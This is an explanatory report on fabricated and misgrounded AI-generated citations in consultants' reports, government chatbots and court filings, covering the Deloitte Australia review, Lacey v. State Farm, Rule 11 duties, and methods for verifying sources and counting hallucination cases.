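Deloitte explained the errors on September 2 in a letter released by the Department of Finance, which oversees government contracts. At the end of the project, staff used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house AI platform, for two publishing tasks. They asked a model to shorten a prepared summary of *Amato*. They also asked it to complete and format the draft citations, using the source list and a style guide they provided. Staff were trained to check AI output against the sources, and their review corrected some errors but missed others.

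This resembles what happened to Anthropic's footnote in the music publishers' case, where Claude changed a real article's title and authors while formatting the citation. Formatting explains some of Deloitte's errors well, such as the swapped first names. It is harder to see how formatting could produce six page ranges in a book that does not exist, unless "complete" meant filling gaps where the draft had no source. Two web addresses in the footnotes each end in part of a domain name followed by a plus sign and a number. ChatGPT labels groups of web sources this way, and the labels can be copied along with an answer. This suggests that ChatGPT supplied those two addresses, though it does not show who checked the pages.

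DEWR had agreed in advance to one use of AI, a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing the computer code. In a letter of September 8, deputy secretary Tania Rishniw disputed Deloitte's statement that it had told the department what caused the errors. She wrote that Deloitte staff had apologised for poorly transcribed citations but had never attributed them to AI. Deloitte had also acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. Rishniw asked Deloitte to repay the last instalment, A$97,587.11.

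#### The department's table of references

After the complaints, DEWR officials checked the references and marked each one "Accurate" or "Review required". The table for the full report has about 140 entries, and about a third are marked "Review required". Some of these have minor faults, such as a missing co-author or a web page with a newer version, and others are references that the checker could not find.

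The officials also missed some wrong details. The footnotes cite an ombudsman's report on debt recovery five times as "Report No 3 of 2017", but it is actually Report No 2. The checker noticed the problem in three of the footnotes and marked the other two accurate. The two parts of the table list the same article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney under different journals, and both entries are marked "Accurate". For *Amato*, the checker noted that the case existed but that they could not find the decision. They did not record that its number led to a different case.

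#### Whether the findings were unaffected

On August 22 Deloitte told the department that the errors were "limited to the footnotes and Reference list only" and sent replacement references. It replaced all six citations to the non-existent Crawford book with citations to one real chapter, without page numbers. It replaced a non-existent article by Carolyn Adams on social security with her article about the structure of Australia's information commissioner's office and another article on regulation in general.

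Crawford's co-author on that chapter, Janina Boughey, looked at the new references for the Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte report suspected of containing AI invented quote* (2025). She said the works did not support one citation and might support two others "though not in any particularised way". Crawford agreed, and was not convinced that Deloitte had simply cited the wrong publications. In The Guardian's *Deloitte to pay money back to Albanese government after using AI* (2025), Rudge said the corrected report sometimes replaced one false reference with five or more real ones. He said this suggested that the original claim had not come from any particular source.

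These objections are convincing about how Deloitte wrote the passages, but they do not prove the passages false. The findings about the computer system rest mostly on other evidence, such as internal documents and interviews. A draft report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government agencies, also gives them some outside support. According to the DEWR minute of July 21, written before anyone had reported the errors, the draft shared themes with Deloitte's report, including poor alignment with the legislation. Rudge himself hesitated to call the whole report illegitimate because other evidence pointed to similar conclusions. But agreement on themes does not confirm each recommendation, and both inquiries drew on information from the same department.

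The claim is weaker for the legal passages. *Amato* ended in consent orders, which a court makes on terms the parties have agreed, so there was no reasoned judgment to quote. Deloitte nevertheless presented it as a decided case and attributed to the judge a statement about who has to prove a welfare debt. A department deciding how to run a penalty system lawfully could have taken that statement as a binding rule. On September 26 Deloitte said it had corrected the *Amato* summary on page 58, in the body of the report, so the errors had not been confined to the footnotes. It still maintained that no finding or recommendation had changed.

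Deloitte had cited Carney's real article under the wrong title to support a recommendation for a more modular system. A critic told the department that Carney argues against "excessive restricted conditionality", meaning too many rigid conditions on benefits. Deloitte replied that modular software could make the system more flexible, so the conflict was "largely academic". Deloitte's own argument for the design may be good, but a reader would have taken the footnote to mean that Carney supported the recommendation.

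#### The refund and the corrected versions

Deloitte repaid A$97,587, according to *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), the Australian Greens party's account of a Senate hearing. The refund was about 22% of the price. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reported that by December the Department of Finance was reviewing Deloitte's listing as an approved supplier.

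The first corrected version, dated September 26, went online on October 3. Fortune (2025) reported that it no longer contained the invented quotation or the references to non-existent reports, and that it disclosed the use of an OpenAI model. But the disclosure concerned the tool that the department had approved for the computer code. According to The Guardian, Deloitte did not attribute the errors to AI. The update note, which the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, mentions corrected citations and an amended *Amato* summary, and repeats that the substance was unaffected.

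The web page for the report, DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), described these changes as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". DEWR has since replaced that version too, with one dated February 3, 2026. The department's notice gives "identified corrections" as the reason but doesn't list them. Someone who relied on an earlier version would have to compare it with the current one to learn whether a passage they used had changed.

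Deloitte faced similar complaints in Canada. In *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, Paoli (2025) described a healthcare report for a provincial government that cited several fake studies under real researchers' names. Deloitte again said that its findings were unaffected. In *Watchdog says it can't investigate Deloitte over use of AI*, Brake (2026) reported that Deloitte had helped the government write its response to his newspaper's questions. A client that has paid for a report and announced plans based on it also has reasons to defend it, so neither party may want to look for further errors.

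### Official chatbots

A business owner may also get compliance advice from a government website. New York City launched a chatbot on its MyCity site in October 2023 to answer businesses' questions about local rules. In March 2024 The Markup, a technology news organisation, reported that the chatbot gave advice that would lead businesses to break the law. According to its answers, employers could take a share of their workers' tips, landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, and shops could refuse cash. State law bars employers from taking tips, and city law generally forbids the other two practices.

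These were plain misstatements, which are easier to find than omissions because a tester who knows the law can ask about tips and see that the answer is wrong. An owner who asks because they do not know the rule is much less able to spot the error, and the city's name on the page gives them a good reason to trust the reply. No lawyer or compliance officer reads the answer before the owner acts on it.

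### What regulators and professional bodies expect

The FDA applied the ordinary duty to approve procedures and left the firm responsible for whatever the AI wrote. The same approach would work for many other kinds of regulated document. If a rule already requires a competent person to approve a document, arguing that the rule never mentions AI does not help the firm.

Companies can also use guidance from COSO, a private body whose framework for internal control is commonly used in financial reporting. Deloitte's *COSO AI framework* summarises COSO's guidance on controlling generative AI within an organisation. The guidance does not have the force of regulation. Controls can also fail. Deloitte had training, a policy and a review step in Australia, but the errors still got through. In September 2026, Gaetano reported in *False info, real problems* that even the world's largest accounting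 firms had not brought hallucinations under control.

### A procedure for one requirement

A company can rely less on the model by working from a list of duties. Suppose a firm that makes a medicated skin cream asks a model for a production procedure and wants to know whether the draft meets 21 CFR 211.100, the section on which the validation finding at Purolea was based.

First, a person reads the legal text and lists each duty on its own row, because a row that combined two duties could pass when the draft met only one. The section requires written procedures designed to ensure that the drug has the identity, strength, quality and purity its maker claims. The quality control unit has to approve those procedures. Employees have to follow them, record each step when they perform it, and record and justify any deviation.

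The list is still incomplete, because section 211.100 does not use the word "validation", although the FDA treats validation as part of the duty to have procedures that ensure quality. Someone who copied only that section could therefore repeat the omission that Purolea blamed on its AI agent. The person making the list also has to follow cross-references and read the regulator's guidance and published warning letters. Section 211.110, for example, requires controls that validate the performance of processes that could make a product vary.

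Each row also needs a link to its source and the date of the text, so that a reviewer can find the duties that need another look after an amendment. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* shows why dates matter. The department accepted that its system had not properly reflected changes made to the law in 2022.

The firm then compares the model's draft with the list. The draft in this table is invented for illustration.

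| Duty | Source and date | What the draft contains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have written procedures that ensure the drug's quality | 211.100(a), read December 1, 2026 | Steps for mixing, filling and labelling | Present, but an expert must judge whether they are adequate |
| Validate the process before distribution | 211.100 as the FDA applied it on April 2, 2026 | Nothing | Missing |
| Get the quality control unit's approval | 211.22(c) and 211.100(a), read December 1, 2026 | Approval by the production manager | Wrong person |
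| Record each step when performing it | 211.100(b), read December 1, 2026 | Records completed at the end of the shift | Wrong time |
| Record and justify deviations | 211.100(b), read December 1, 2026 | A space to record deviations | No justification required |

A reviewer should also check that each duty in the draft is on the list. If one is not, the model may have invented it, or the person who made the list may have missed it. Someone has to find out which before employees start following the procedure.

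Finally, a named and qualified person approves the document. For a drug maker, that person must come from the quality unit. An owner who doesn't know what process validation is can't fill the role, and the FDA advised Purolea to hire a qualified consultant. The approver should check the evidence as well as the wording. A promise to validate the process does not satisfy the duty, so the row needs a completed validation report before the firm ships anything.

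Approval should apply to one exact version of a document. If anyone then uses a model to shorten, format or translate it, the changed parts need checking again. Deloitte's staff used AI to format citations after the analysis was finished, when a reader might have assumed that the hard checking was done.

| Error | Step that would have caught it |
|---|---|
| Purolea did not validate its process | Comparison with the list, if its author had read the FDA's guidance |
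| Purolea did not review its AI-written documents | Approval by a named person |
| Deloitte cited sections of the Act that the department could not find | Listing duties from the Act itself |
| Deloitte cited an imaginary book, an invented quotation and a migration case's number | Linking each statement to a source that someone has opened |
| Deloitte cited Carney for a recommendation he may not support | Approval by someone who knows the field and has read the article |
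| MyCity's chatbot gave employers permission to take tips | Comparing its answers with a list of employers' duties before launch |

For a chatbot, the agency can turn each row into several test questions, worded as a shop owner would ask them. It should repeat the test after every change to the model or the law. Passing would not prove that every answer will be right, since users will ask questions that nobody tested. But an agency that finds the tips error before launch can correct it or stop the chatbot from answering questions about tips.

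Checking sources takes a reasonable amount of time for documents this important. At ten minutes each, checking the 140 entries in Deloitte's report would take about 23 hours, a small part of a A$440,000 contract. Confirming that a long article supports a recommendation can take much longer, so the firm should start with the sources its legal conclusions depend on.

The hardest part is knowing which laws belong on the list. A complete list for section 211.100 would not have included the requirement that Purolea get FDA approval for its shingles and herpes remedies, because that requirement comes from section 505(a) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, not the manufacturing regulations. The approver therefore has to confirm that the list covers the right laws before anyone compares a draft with it. For a new product or line of business, that may require outside advice.

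## Signing a document and passing it to others

A federal regulation requires a drug maker's quality unit to approve the company's procedures. A lawyer who signs a court document takes on a similar responsibility. The person who signs has often received the draft from someone else, and some serious failures happened because each person in the chain believed another had checked the citations.

### What a signature on a court filing promises

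Under Rule 11(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs or files a paper in a US federal civil case, including a self-represented litigant, certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it, and that its factual claims have evidence behind them. They certify this as their belief after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", not as a guarantee that every statement is right.

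In *Lifetime Well LLC v. ibspot.com Inc*, Kearney (2026), a federal judge in Pennsylvania, treats reading the cited authorities as part of that inquiry. Kearney quotes an appeals court that could think of no other way for lawyers to ensure the law supports their arguments. The duty stays with the signer even if an assistant or another firm wrote the draft. In Kearney's circuit, negligence is enough for a breach, so a lawyer who sincerely believed a fake case was real can still break the rule.

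Rule 11 covers only papers presented to a court, so someone who writes an advice letter or a compliance procedure makes no such promise. *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom* points out that the rule also excludes discovery, when the parties exchange evidence. Rule 26(g) attaches a similar promise to signatures on discovery papers.

Lawyers' professional duties are wider. State conduct rules, which mostly follow a model by the American Bar Association (ABA), require lawyers to be competent, to be candid with courts and to supervise the people who work for them. Candour includes correcting any false statement of law they have already made to a court. In July 2024, the ABA's Formal Opinion 512 applied these duties to generative AI. It advised lawyers to understand the limits of their tools, check citations before filing, set policies and train their staff. Several state bars, including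 those of Kentucky, New Mexico and North Carolina, also issued opinions that year (APTA, 2025).

The ABA's opinion is advisory. It says the amount of checking needed depends on the tool and the task, and suggests that a tool designed for legal work may need less. That suggestion now looks doubtful, because the lawyer in *United States v. Farris* used such a tool and filed invented quotations.

England and Wales have no direct equivalent of Rule 11. The statement of truth on a claim covers facts, while accuracy about the law is part of a lawyer's duty not to mislead the court. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the High Court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources even when someone else did the research. American lawyers are likewise responsible for authorities that someone else found. In a case heard alongside *Ayinde*, a solicitor had relied on his client's research.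 The court also expected heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps against such errors. Charlotin, the scholar who maintains the public tracker of false citations, lists a November 2025 matter in the UK's Upper Tribunal with one fabricated and four misrepresented authorities. The lawyer was referred to a professional regulator.

### *Lacey v. State Farm*

Jacquelyn Lacey was suing her insurer, State Farm, and the two sides disagreed about which documents State Farm could withhold as privileged. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master to decide such disputes. On April 7, 2025, Wilner asked both sides for an additional brief, due a week later. The law firms Ellis George and K&L Gates represented Lacey.

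Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, was busy preparing for another trial when he emailed the K&L Gates lawyers an outline with case citations on April 9. He had researched it partly with CoCounsel, Google's Gemini and Westlaw's AI tool but did not tell them. A K&L Gates associate turned the outline into a brief. He verified the cases he found himself on Westlaw but assumed that Copeland's were "already cite checked", because he had once worked at Ellis George and trusted its standards. A K&L Gates partner commented on the argument and assumed that someone would check the citations before filing. Ellis George took over the final version, and Copeland assumed that someone had already checked them.

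The brief therefore mixed verified and unverified citations, and nothing in the draft showed which were which. About nine of its 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using AI tools unless they had special training, and neither of the two who worked on the brief had access to one. The errors reached them in an email from a trusted colleague, which the policy could not prevent.

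Wilner could not confirm two of the authorities and emailed the lawyers about them on April 14. They sent a revised brief the same day, with a note that the citations had been "addressed and updated". They had fixed those two, but about half a dozen other errors remained. The K&L Gates partner later explained that he had thought the only errors were the ones Wilner had noticed. When Wilner ordered a full explanation, all three lawyers checked every citation, as they could have done after his first email, and reported the errors within three days.

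Wilner wrote that the cited authorities had persuaded him, or at least intrigued him, so he looked them up to learn more and found that they did not exist. He said he had almost included the false material in a judicial order.

The lawyers argued that the brief's legal propositions were correct and that State Farm had lost nothing, because both sides had filed at the same time. Wilner called this "a pretty weak no-harm, no-foul defense". K&L Gates added that it had neither signed nor filed the brief. That argument has some merit under Rule 11, which applies to the people who present a paper to the court, but Wilner also relied on a court's inherent power to punish bad faith. He found that the lawyers had together acted recklessly in trying to influence his decision.

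He disregarded the briefs, denied Lacey the documents and other relief she wanted, and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. Of that, $26,100 covered his fees for dealing with the problem. Lacey paid none of it, but she lost the dispute over the documents because of her lawyers' mistakes.

### Lawyers who sign what others wrote

A lawyer from another state often needs a local member of the court's bar as co-counsel. In *Lifetime Well*, the local lawyer, Jeffrey Goldin, signed and filed a motion by a New York lawyer, Yen-Yi Anderson, without reading the cases it cited. Anderson had not read them either. She had asked a new law clerk, who had just graduated, to "double confirm" the citations. The clerk had researched the motion with Lexis+ AI and Protégé. Kearney's staff found eight defective citations in it.

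The opposing lawyers had already flagged one false quotation. On the same day, Anderson's firm met the clerk about undisclosed AI use in two other cases, but nobody went back to the motion. Kearney held that both lawyers had broken Rule 11, writing, "Local counsel is not a rubber stamp." He fined Anderson $4,000 but did not fine Goldin, who had accepted responsibility and changed how he worked.

A federal magistrate judge in Delaware reached a similar result in a decision reported in November 2026. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the judge found that three lawyers had violated rules of professional conduct through a brief with AI-generated authorities. Two received $3,000 sanctions. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors, and he was not fined. Receiving the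 brief late did not excuse him, since the judge still found him in breach. The local lawyers in both cases had accepted the blame, which may explain the leniency better than receiving a draft late does.

A lawyer who signs a colleague's work can also have to pay more than the colleague. Kearney cites *N.Z. v. Fenix International*, in which the lawyer who used ChatGPT paid $3,000 and the co-counsel who signed paid $10,000. The signing firm normally checked sections written by other firms but skipped the check because it had long worked with this lawyer.

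Lawyers can also rely too much on local counsel. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes a decision about a lawyer named Rajan, who said he focused on business work and relied on local counsel to manage court filings. The court did not accept this explanation, given that he had practised for nearly 40 years. The same problem occurs within a single office. In *Lipe v. Albuquerque Public Schools*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico, a lawyer signed filings prepared by a paralegal and a contractor without verifying any citation. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that lawyers cannot delegate their duties of candour and reasonable inquiry to a paralegal or an AI program.

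In the *Iovino Declaration*, a sworn statement filed in 2024 in a dispute over a defective brief, the brief's author called checking citations a "clerical and ministerial duty" and said that co-counsel are not expected to do it for each other. Dividing the work makes sense, because a client should not have to pay four lawyers to do the same checks. But the division works only if everyone knows who is doing the checking, and in *Lacey* nobody checked. Checking citations is also not merely clerical, because deciding whether a case supports a statement takes legal judgement.

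### New rules on verification

By early December 2026, some courts and bar associations had decided that the general duties needed a more specific rule.

| Rule | Who has to act | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida Supreme Court amendment, No. SC2026-0673 | People who file court papers | Verify that the authorities exist and that the citations are accurate | Adopted in late May 2026 |
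| Texas proposal | People who sign filings | Represent that citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | Still a proposal in October 2026 |
| State Bar of California proposal | Lawyers, as part of their duty of candour | Verify that authorities exist and are accurate | Comments closed on May 4, 2026; still a proposal in October |
| California Rule of Court 10.430(d)(3) | Courts that permit generative AI | Adopt a policy that makes judges and staff take reasonable steps to verify AI material and correct errors | In force |
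| California Standard 10.80(b)(3) | Judges who use generative AI in deciding cases | Take reasonable steps to verify the material, including work by others on their behalf | In effect since September 1, 2025, as a recommendation |

UNC Law Library describes the Florida amendment, and *Commit or Abstain?* describes the two proposals. The State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?* reprints a court decision that includes the California rule and standard.

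The wording of these rules affects which errors they cover. A requirement that authorities exist and be accurately cited clearly covers fabricated and mismatched citations, but whether it covers misgrounded ones depends on how courts read "accurately cited". The Texas proposal covers more of the substance because it mentions holdings, although a lawyer could argue that an overstated holding is not a "fabricated" one. None of the rules mentions omissions, but Rule 11 is broader because an argument that depends on an overruled case may not be "warranted by existing law", even if the citation is perfect.

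### Disclosing AI use or verifying every citation

Many judges have instead required lawyers to disclose that they used AI. Ehrlich (2025) counted 106 such orders, rules and policies in a public table in August 2025. Most well-known examples combine disclosure with verification. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Another Federal Judge Issues a Standing Order* reproduces an early order in which Judge Michael Baylson required lawyers to disclose if they had used AI "in any way" and to certify that every citation was accurate. Judge Stanley Blumenfeld requires a separate declaration from anyone who uses generative AI to produce any part of a filing.

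Disclosing AI use lets the judge and the other side know which filings may need a closer look. It also gives the signing lawyer a reason to ask colleagues how they wrote their parts. If Copeland had mentioned AI in his email, the associate might well have checked the outline. A court can limit the burden by requiring disclosure only from someone who has already caused a problem. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Requiring Certification on Use of Generative AI* did so in 2025, after a litigant filed a motion with false citations.

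The main weakness of disclosure is that signers can only disclose what they know. Goldin did not know that Anderson's clerk had used AI, and the K&L Gates lawyers did not know about Copeland's research. All of them could honestly have declared that they had not used AI. A false citation can also reach a lawyer whose office uses no AI. In a 2026 California appeal over a pet dog, a lawyer repeated a citation to an invented case that her client had taken from a Reddit article. She said she had assumed that citations in the trial court's record "had already been vetted".

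Rules tied to a type of tool also need a definition of that tool. One judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio banned the use of AI to prepare filings but exempted information from legal search engines such as Westlaw and LexisNexis. Both now include generative AI, and the false citations in *Lifetime Well* came from a clerk who used LexisNexis tools. Baylson's phrase "in any way" is too broad, because AI is now part of so many search engines and word processors that nearly every lawyer would have to disclose something, and the judge would learn little from the disclosures.

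Enforcement is also uncertain. According to *ai sanction cases archive* (2025), a personal blog, a litigant in *Allen v. Amazon* did not make a disclosure required by a local Texas rule, and the court declined to impose a sanction. Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence* reports that Magistrate Judge Fuentes in Illinois pulled back his order on generative AI about a year after issuing it.

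Others would rely mainly on existing court rules. *Do We Really Need GenAI Standing Orders* (2023) objected that lawyers would have to look up each judge's order in each case. It argued instead for a public notice reminding lawyers of their duties, or consistent court-wide rules adopted after public comment. Kearney's decision supports part of this argument, because he needed only Rule 11 to find both lawyers in breach.

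But "reasonable inquiry" is vague enough to argue about. Anderson argued that asking her clerk to confirm the citations was reasonable, and she lost only after Kearney reviewed the case law on delegation. An explicit duty to verify leaves less room for that defence. It is also easier for self-represented litigants to follow, since they can't be expected to know how appeals courts have interpreted Rule 11. A court-wide rule that requires verification whatever tool was used therefore seems the best option, though there is no good evidence yet that any of the options reduces false citations. Lawyers who ignored three years of publicity about Rule 11 may ignore a new rule too. Disclosure is more useful within the team, where the person who receives a draft can still act on it.

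### Keeping a record of what has been checked

Some judges now order lawyers to improve their office procedures. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Maine told a lawyer to create "clear procedures" at her firm to prevent a repeat. The cases above suggest that such procedures should require a record for each citation of where it came from, who checked it, what they opened and what they confirmed. The entries in this table are invented.

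| Citation | Where it came from | What the checker opened | What the checker confirmed | Who and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, page 212 | Search on Westlaw | The whole decision and its citator entry | Name, page, quotation, holding and current status | Associate, April 11 |
| Case B, page 489 | Co-counsel's outline, written with AI | Nothing | Nothing | Nobody |
| Case C, page 31 | Letter from the client | The first page | Name and number only | Paralegal, April 12 |

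With this table, the K&L Gates associate would have seen that nobody had opened Case B. An entry such as "cite-checked" is too vague, because the paralegal who looked at the first page of Case C and the associate who read all of Case A might both write it. Every citation, including one from a senior colleague, a client or a court's own order, should count as unchecked until someone fills in its row.

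Lawyers should send the sources along with the draft. After *Lifetime Well*, Goldin agreed with Anderson's firm that he would receive each filing at least 48 hours before the deadline, with a table of authorities and a copy of every source. A lawyer who gets a brief an hour before it is due can't do much except sign or refuse. The agreement will be hard to keep when time is short, as it was for Anderson, who had only three business days for her motion. When that happens, the lawyers can ask for an extension or cite fewer cases.

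The record helps the signer, but the signer should still open and read the attached sources, because a model can fill in a checking table as easily as it can write a brief. After the judge raised the problem, Anderson's clerk produced a spreadsheet explaining every citation, and two AI detectors rated the explanations as entirely AI-generated. Detectors can be wrong, though, and Kearney criticised Anderson for describing automated tools instead of reading the cases herself.

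A record, like the approval of a compliance procedure, applies to only one version of a document. In *Lacey*, a legal assistant noticed before one of the filings that the team was working from several drafts, and Copeland later realised that nobody had thoroughly checked any of them. Any later edit to a citation resets its row to unchecked, and a report of one false citation resets the whole table. In both *Lacey* and *Lifetime Well*, the lawyers received a warning about one or two citations and left the rest unchanged. Rechecking all 27 citations in the *Lacey* brief at ten minutes each would have taken four and a half hours.

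The same record works for documents that never go to court. A column listing what the checker opened would have shown that the Australian department checked only the formatting of Deloitte's footnotes.

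## Finding errors after filing and estimating how many are missed

Once a lawyer has filed an unchecked brief, the opposing side, the judge, a law clerk, or an outsider who reads court records has to find its errors. Liu and colleagues cite several courts that consider opponents and court staff badly placed to find them. Some errors go unnoticed, and nobody knows how many, because the public figures include only cases that a court wrote about.

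### Who looks for false citations

The opposing side usually has the most to gain from finding a false citation, because it weakens the argument it supports and the court may make the offender pay for the time spent exposing it. The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces an order requiring an Alabama lawyer, Franklin Hollis Eaton Jr., to pay $55,597 for the time defence lawyers had spent on his misstatements of law. But lawyers can't count on such an award, and a client may not want to pay to have every citation in the other side's brief checked. In ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps*, Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, says that lawyers may once have checked only citations that looked questionable or went beyond routine points.

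Odd wording can reveal a false quotation. *How GenAI is not yet ready for law* (2026), a commentator's column, describes a retired Air Force colonel who was suing over his health coverage. He checked a Justice Department brief because he thought it did not sound like the law it was supposed to be quoting. The brief contained invented quotations, misstated holdings and language that appeared in no regulation.

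Errors that look ordinary are easier to miss. If one of thirty citations is false, a reader who opens five at random has a one in six chance of opening the false one. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law, which are hard to discover (quoted in Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

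Judges and clerks look up authorities because a ruling may rest on them, and they usually become suspicious when they can't find a case. But they have little reason to check a citation that doesn't affect the outcome. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) studied complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, from self-represented plaintiffs in federal court. Complaints with signs of AI drafting cited more authorities than the others, and their cases were more likely to end in dismissal (61.1% against 53.6%). If a judge dismisses a case because the court has no power to hear it, the citations on other points may go unchecked.

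Outsiders are rarely the first to discover an error. According to Slashdot's *'AI Slop' in Court Filings*, volunteers who collect these cases set alerts in legal databases for phrases such as "nonexistent cases", so they find rulings in which a judge has already complained. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, however, Charlotin reports running his own citation checker on a brief in *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, where the court had not determined whether any citation was false. The checker found at least two false citations and several misrepresentations.

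### Two cases in which the court found the errors

In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal, the plaintiff's lawyer used generative AI to "enhance" his opening brief. Bloomberg Law's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer's Duty* reports that 21 of the brief's 23 case quotations were fabricated, so anyone who checked any three would have found a false one. The court discovered the fabrications, which the opposing lawyers had not reported.

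In September 2025 the California Court of Appeal (2025) fined the plaintiff's lawyer $10,000 and published its opinion "as a warning" that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file. The court considered the appeal frivolous but refused the other side's request for legal fees, because that side's lawyers had not alerted the court to the false citations and seemed to have learned of them from the court's order.

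That refusal gives opponents a financial reason to check citations, and other courts have since criticised lawyers who did not. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minneapolis court found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's citations, and held that lawyers must do at least a basic check of the other side's cases. It did not punish him because he had cited no false cases himself. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* quotes the court in *Elizondo v. City of Laredo*, which warned that such errors could "persist undetected" without more diligence.

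Wilkinson objects that it is a "slippery slope" to sanction lawyers whose own filings are accurate. The objection is reasonable, but it applies much less to *Noland*, where the court only declined to reward lawyers for work they had not done.

Both sides cited invented cases in a Mississippi lawsuit that Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, brought against the City of Aberdeen over legal fees. In late 2025, the City's lawyers filed two briefs citing a total of four invented cases, and Withers's lawyers filed one brief citing two. The court could not find the cases and raised the problem on its own initiative. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi's *Order to Show Cause* (2025), Judge Sharion Aycock told the lawyers to attend a hearing and bring two copies of each case.

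The lawyers on both sides first learned from that order that their briefs contained invented cases, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi's *Sanctions Order* (2026). Withers's local counsel, Shauncey Ridgeway, then had an analysis done of every citation in his filings since the case came to Mississippi. Beyond the errors on the court's first list, it turned up misstatements of law and a fake quotation in other filings, and one of the invented cases in a further document.

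Kathleen Wilson, who had drafted those documents, said she had also used her AI program for filings in other cases. In March 2026, two months after Aycock's hearing, she filed two documents in a bankruptcy court that cited nonexistent cases and statutes. The discovery of a lawyer's first false citation is a good reason to check that lawyer's other filings.

Aycock cancelled the trial planned for March. On June 8, 2026, she removed all four lawyers from the case and barred the two out-of-state lawyers from her court for two years (Mississippi Free Press, *AI Hallucinations Prompt Mississippi Judge to Boot All Lawyers From Case*, 2026). The fines totaled $8,000 (Mealey's, *Judge Boots 4 Lawyers From Case After Both Sides Caught Misusing AI*, 2026).

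### Charlotin's database

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the best-known public list of such cases. He includes decisions in which a court or tribunal discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that someone had relied on AI-hallucinated content. He excludes mere allegations, with some exceptions. Many entries record only a warning. He notes that the database does not cover all fake citations. It also excludes documents that never came before a court, such as most compliance procedures and consultants' reports.

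*Commit or Abstain?* reports that the database listed 2,203 matters in October 2026, 1,264 of them from 2026. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 in late December 2025. The October list has 939 matters from before 2026, so Charlotin and his contributors must have added more than 200 of these older decisions after the December count. Even written rulings can therefore take months to reach the list.

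In 933 of the matters, about 42%, someone cited a real authority for something it does not support. That share is a poor guide to how common such misgrounded citations are in all filings. In the January 2026 version, every entry dated January 9 to 23 that recorded a misrepresented authority also recorded an invented case or quotation. A brief whose only fault is a misgrounded citation may seldom qualify for inclusion, because a judge can mistake the error for ordinary bad lawyering and never mention AI.

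Vaquill, a legal data company, counted 1,492 US entries on October 12, 2026. Of these, 885 (about 60%) involved self-represented litigants, 587 involved lawyers, and a few involved others, such as expert witnesses. By comparison, Cohen-Sasson found that self-represented plaintiffs brought about 17% of federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions, after ChatGPT's release.

The comparison is rough, because the database also covers state courts and defendants. Self-represented litigants probably file more false citations, since they often lack legal training and a paid legal research database. But their opponents are often lawyers who have one and can easily find the errors. A lawyer's false citation is more likely to escape notice if the opponent has no lawyer.

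### Why Lexis and Westlaw have different counts

Lexis and Westlaw attach a notice to decisions that discuss or cite suspected hallucinations. In June 2026, UNC Law Library compared the number of decisions carrying these notices to the number of American entries in Charlotin's database.

| List | Federal | State or territorial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin's US entries | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |
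| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

Lexis has 92 more decisions than Westlaw, and state and territorial courts account for 64 of that difference. Most of Charlotin's lead over both is also in state courts. Coverage is a likely reason. The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025) notes that most American court cases are in state trial courts, whose opinions rarely reach Westlaw. Charlotin also takes suggestions from readers, who can send him orders that neither publisher carries.

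The publishers also decide for themselves which rulings need a notice. Both were changing the notice's wording in 2026, so a count based on searching for the old text could miss newer rulings. The Lexis figure, for example, covers only rulings with the older notice.

Matching the lists case by case would show how many rulings they miss. If Lexis and Westlaw had, hypothetically, 700 decisions in common, a standard estimate of the total, including rulings missing from both, would be 889 × 797 ÷ 700, or about 1,012. This method assumes that one publisher's chance of finding a decision does not depend on whether the other found it. Prominent rulings probably reach both, so the true total would be higher. The method can estimate only the number of written decisions, not the number of false citations that no judge noticed.

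### Which lawyers appear in the data

*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* covers the US cases in Charlotin's database that involved lawyers or paralegals. Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, downloaded the database on October 9, 2025. After removing a duplicate and two cases that actually involved self-represented litigants, she had 114 cases decided between June 2023 and October 2025. She read the orders to see which side had filed the errors, and looked up the size of each firm.

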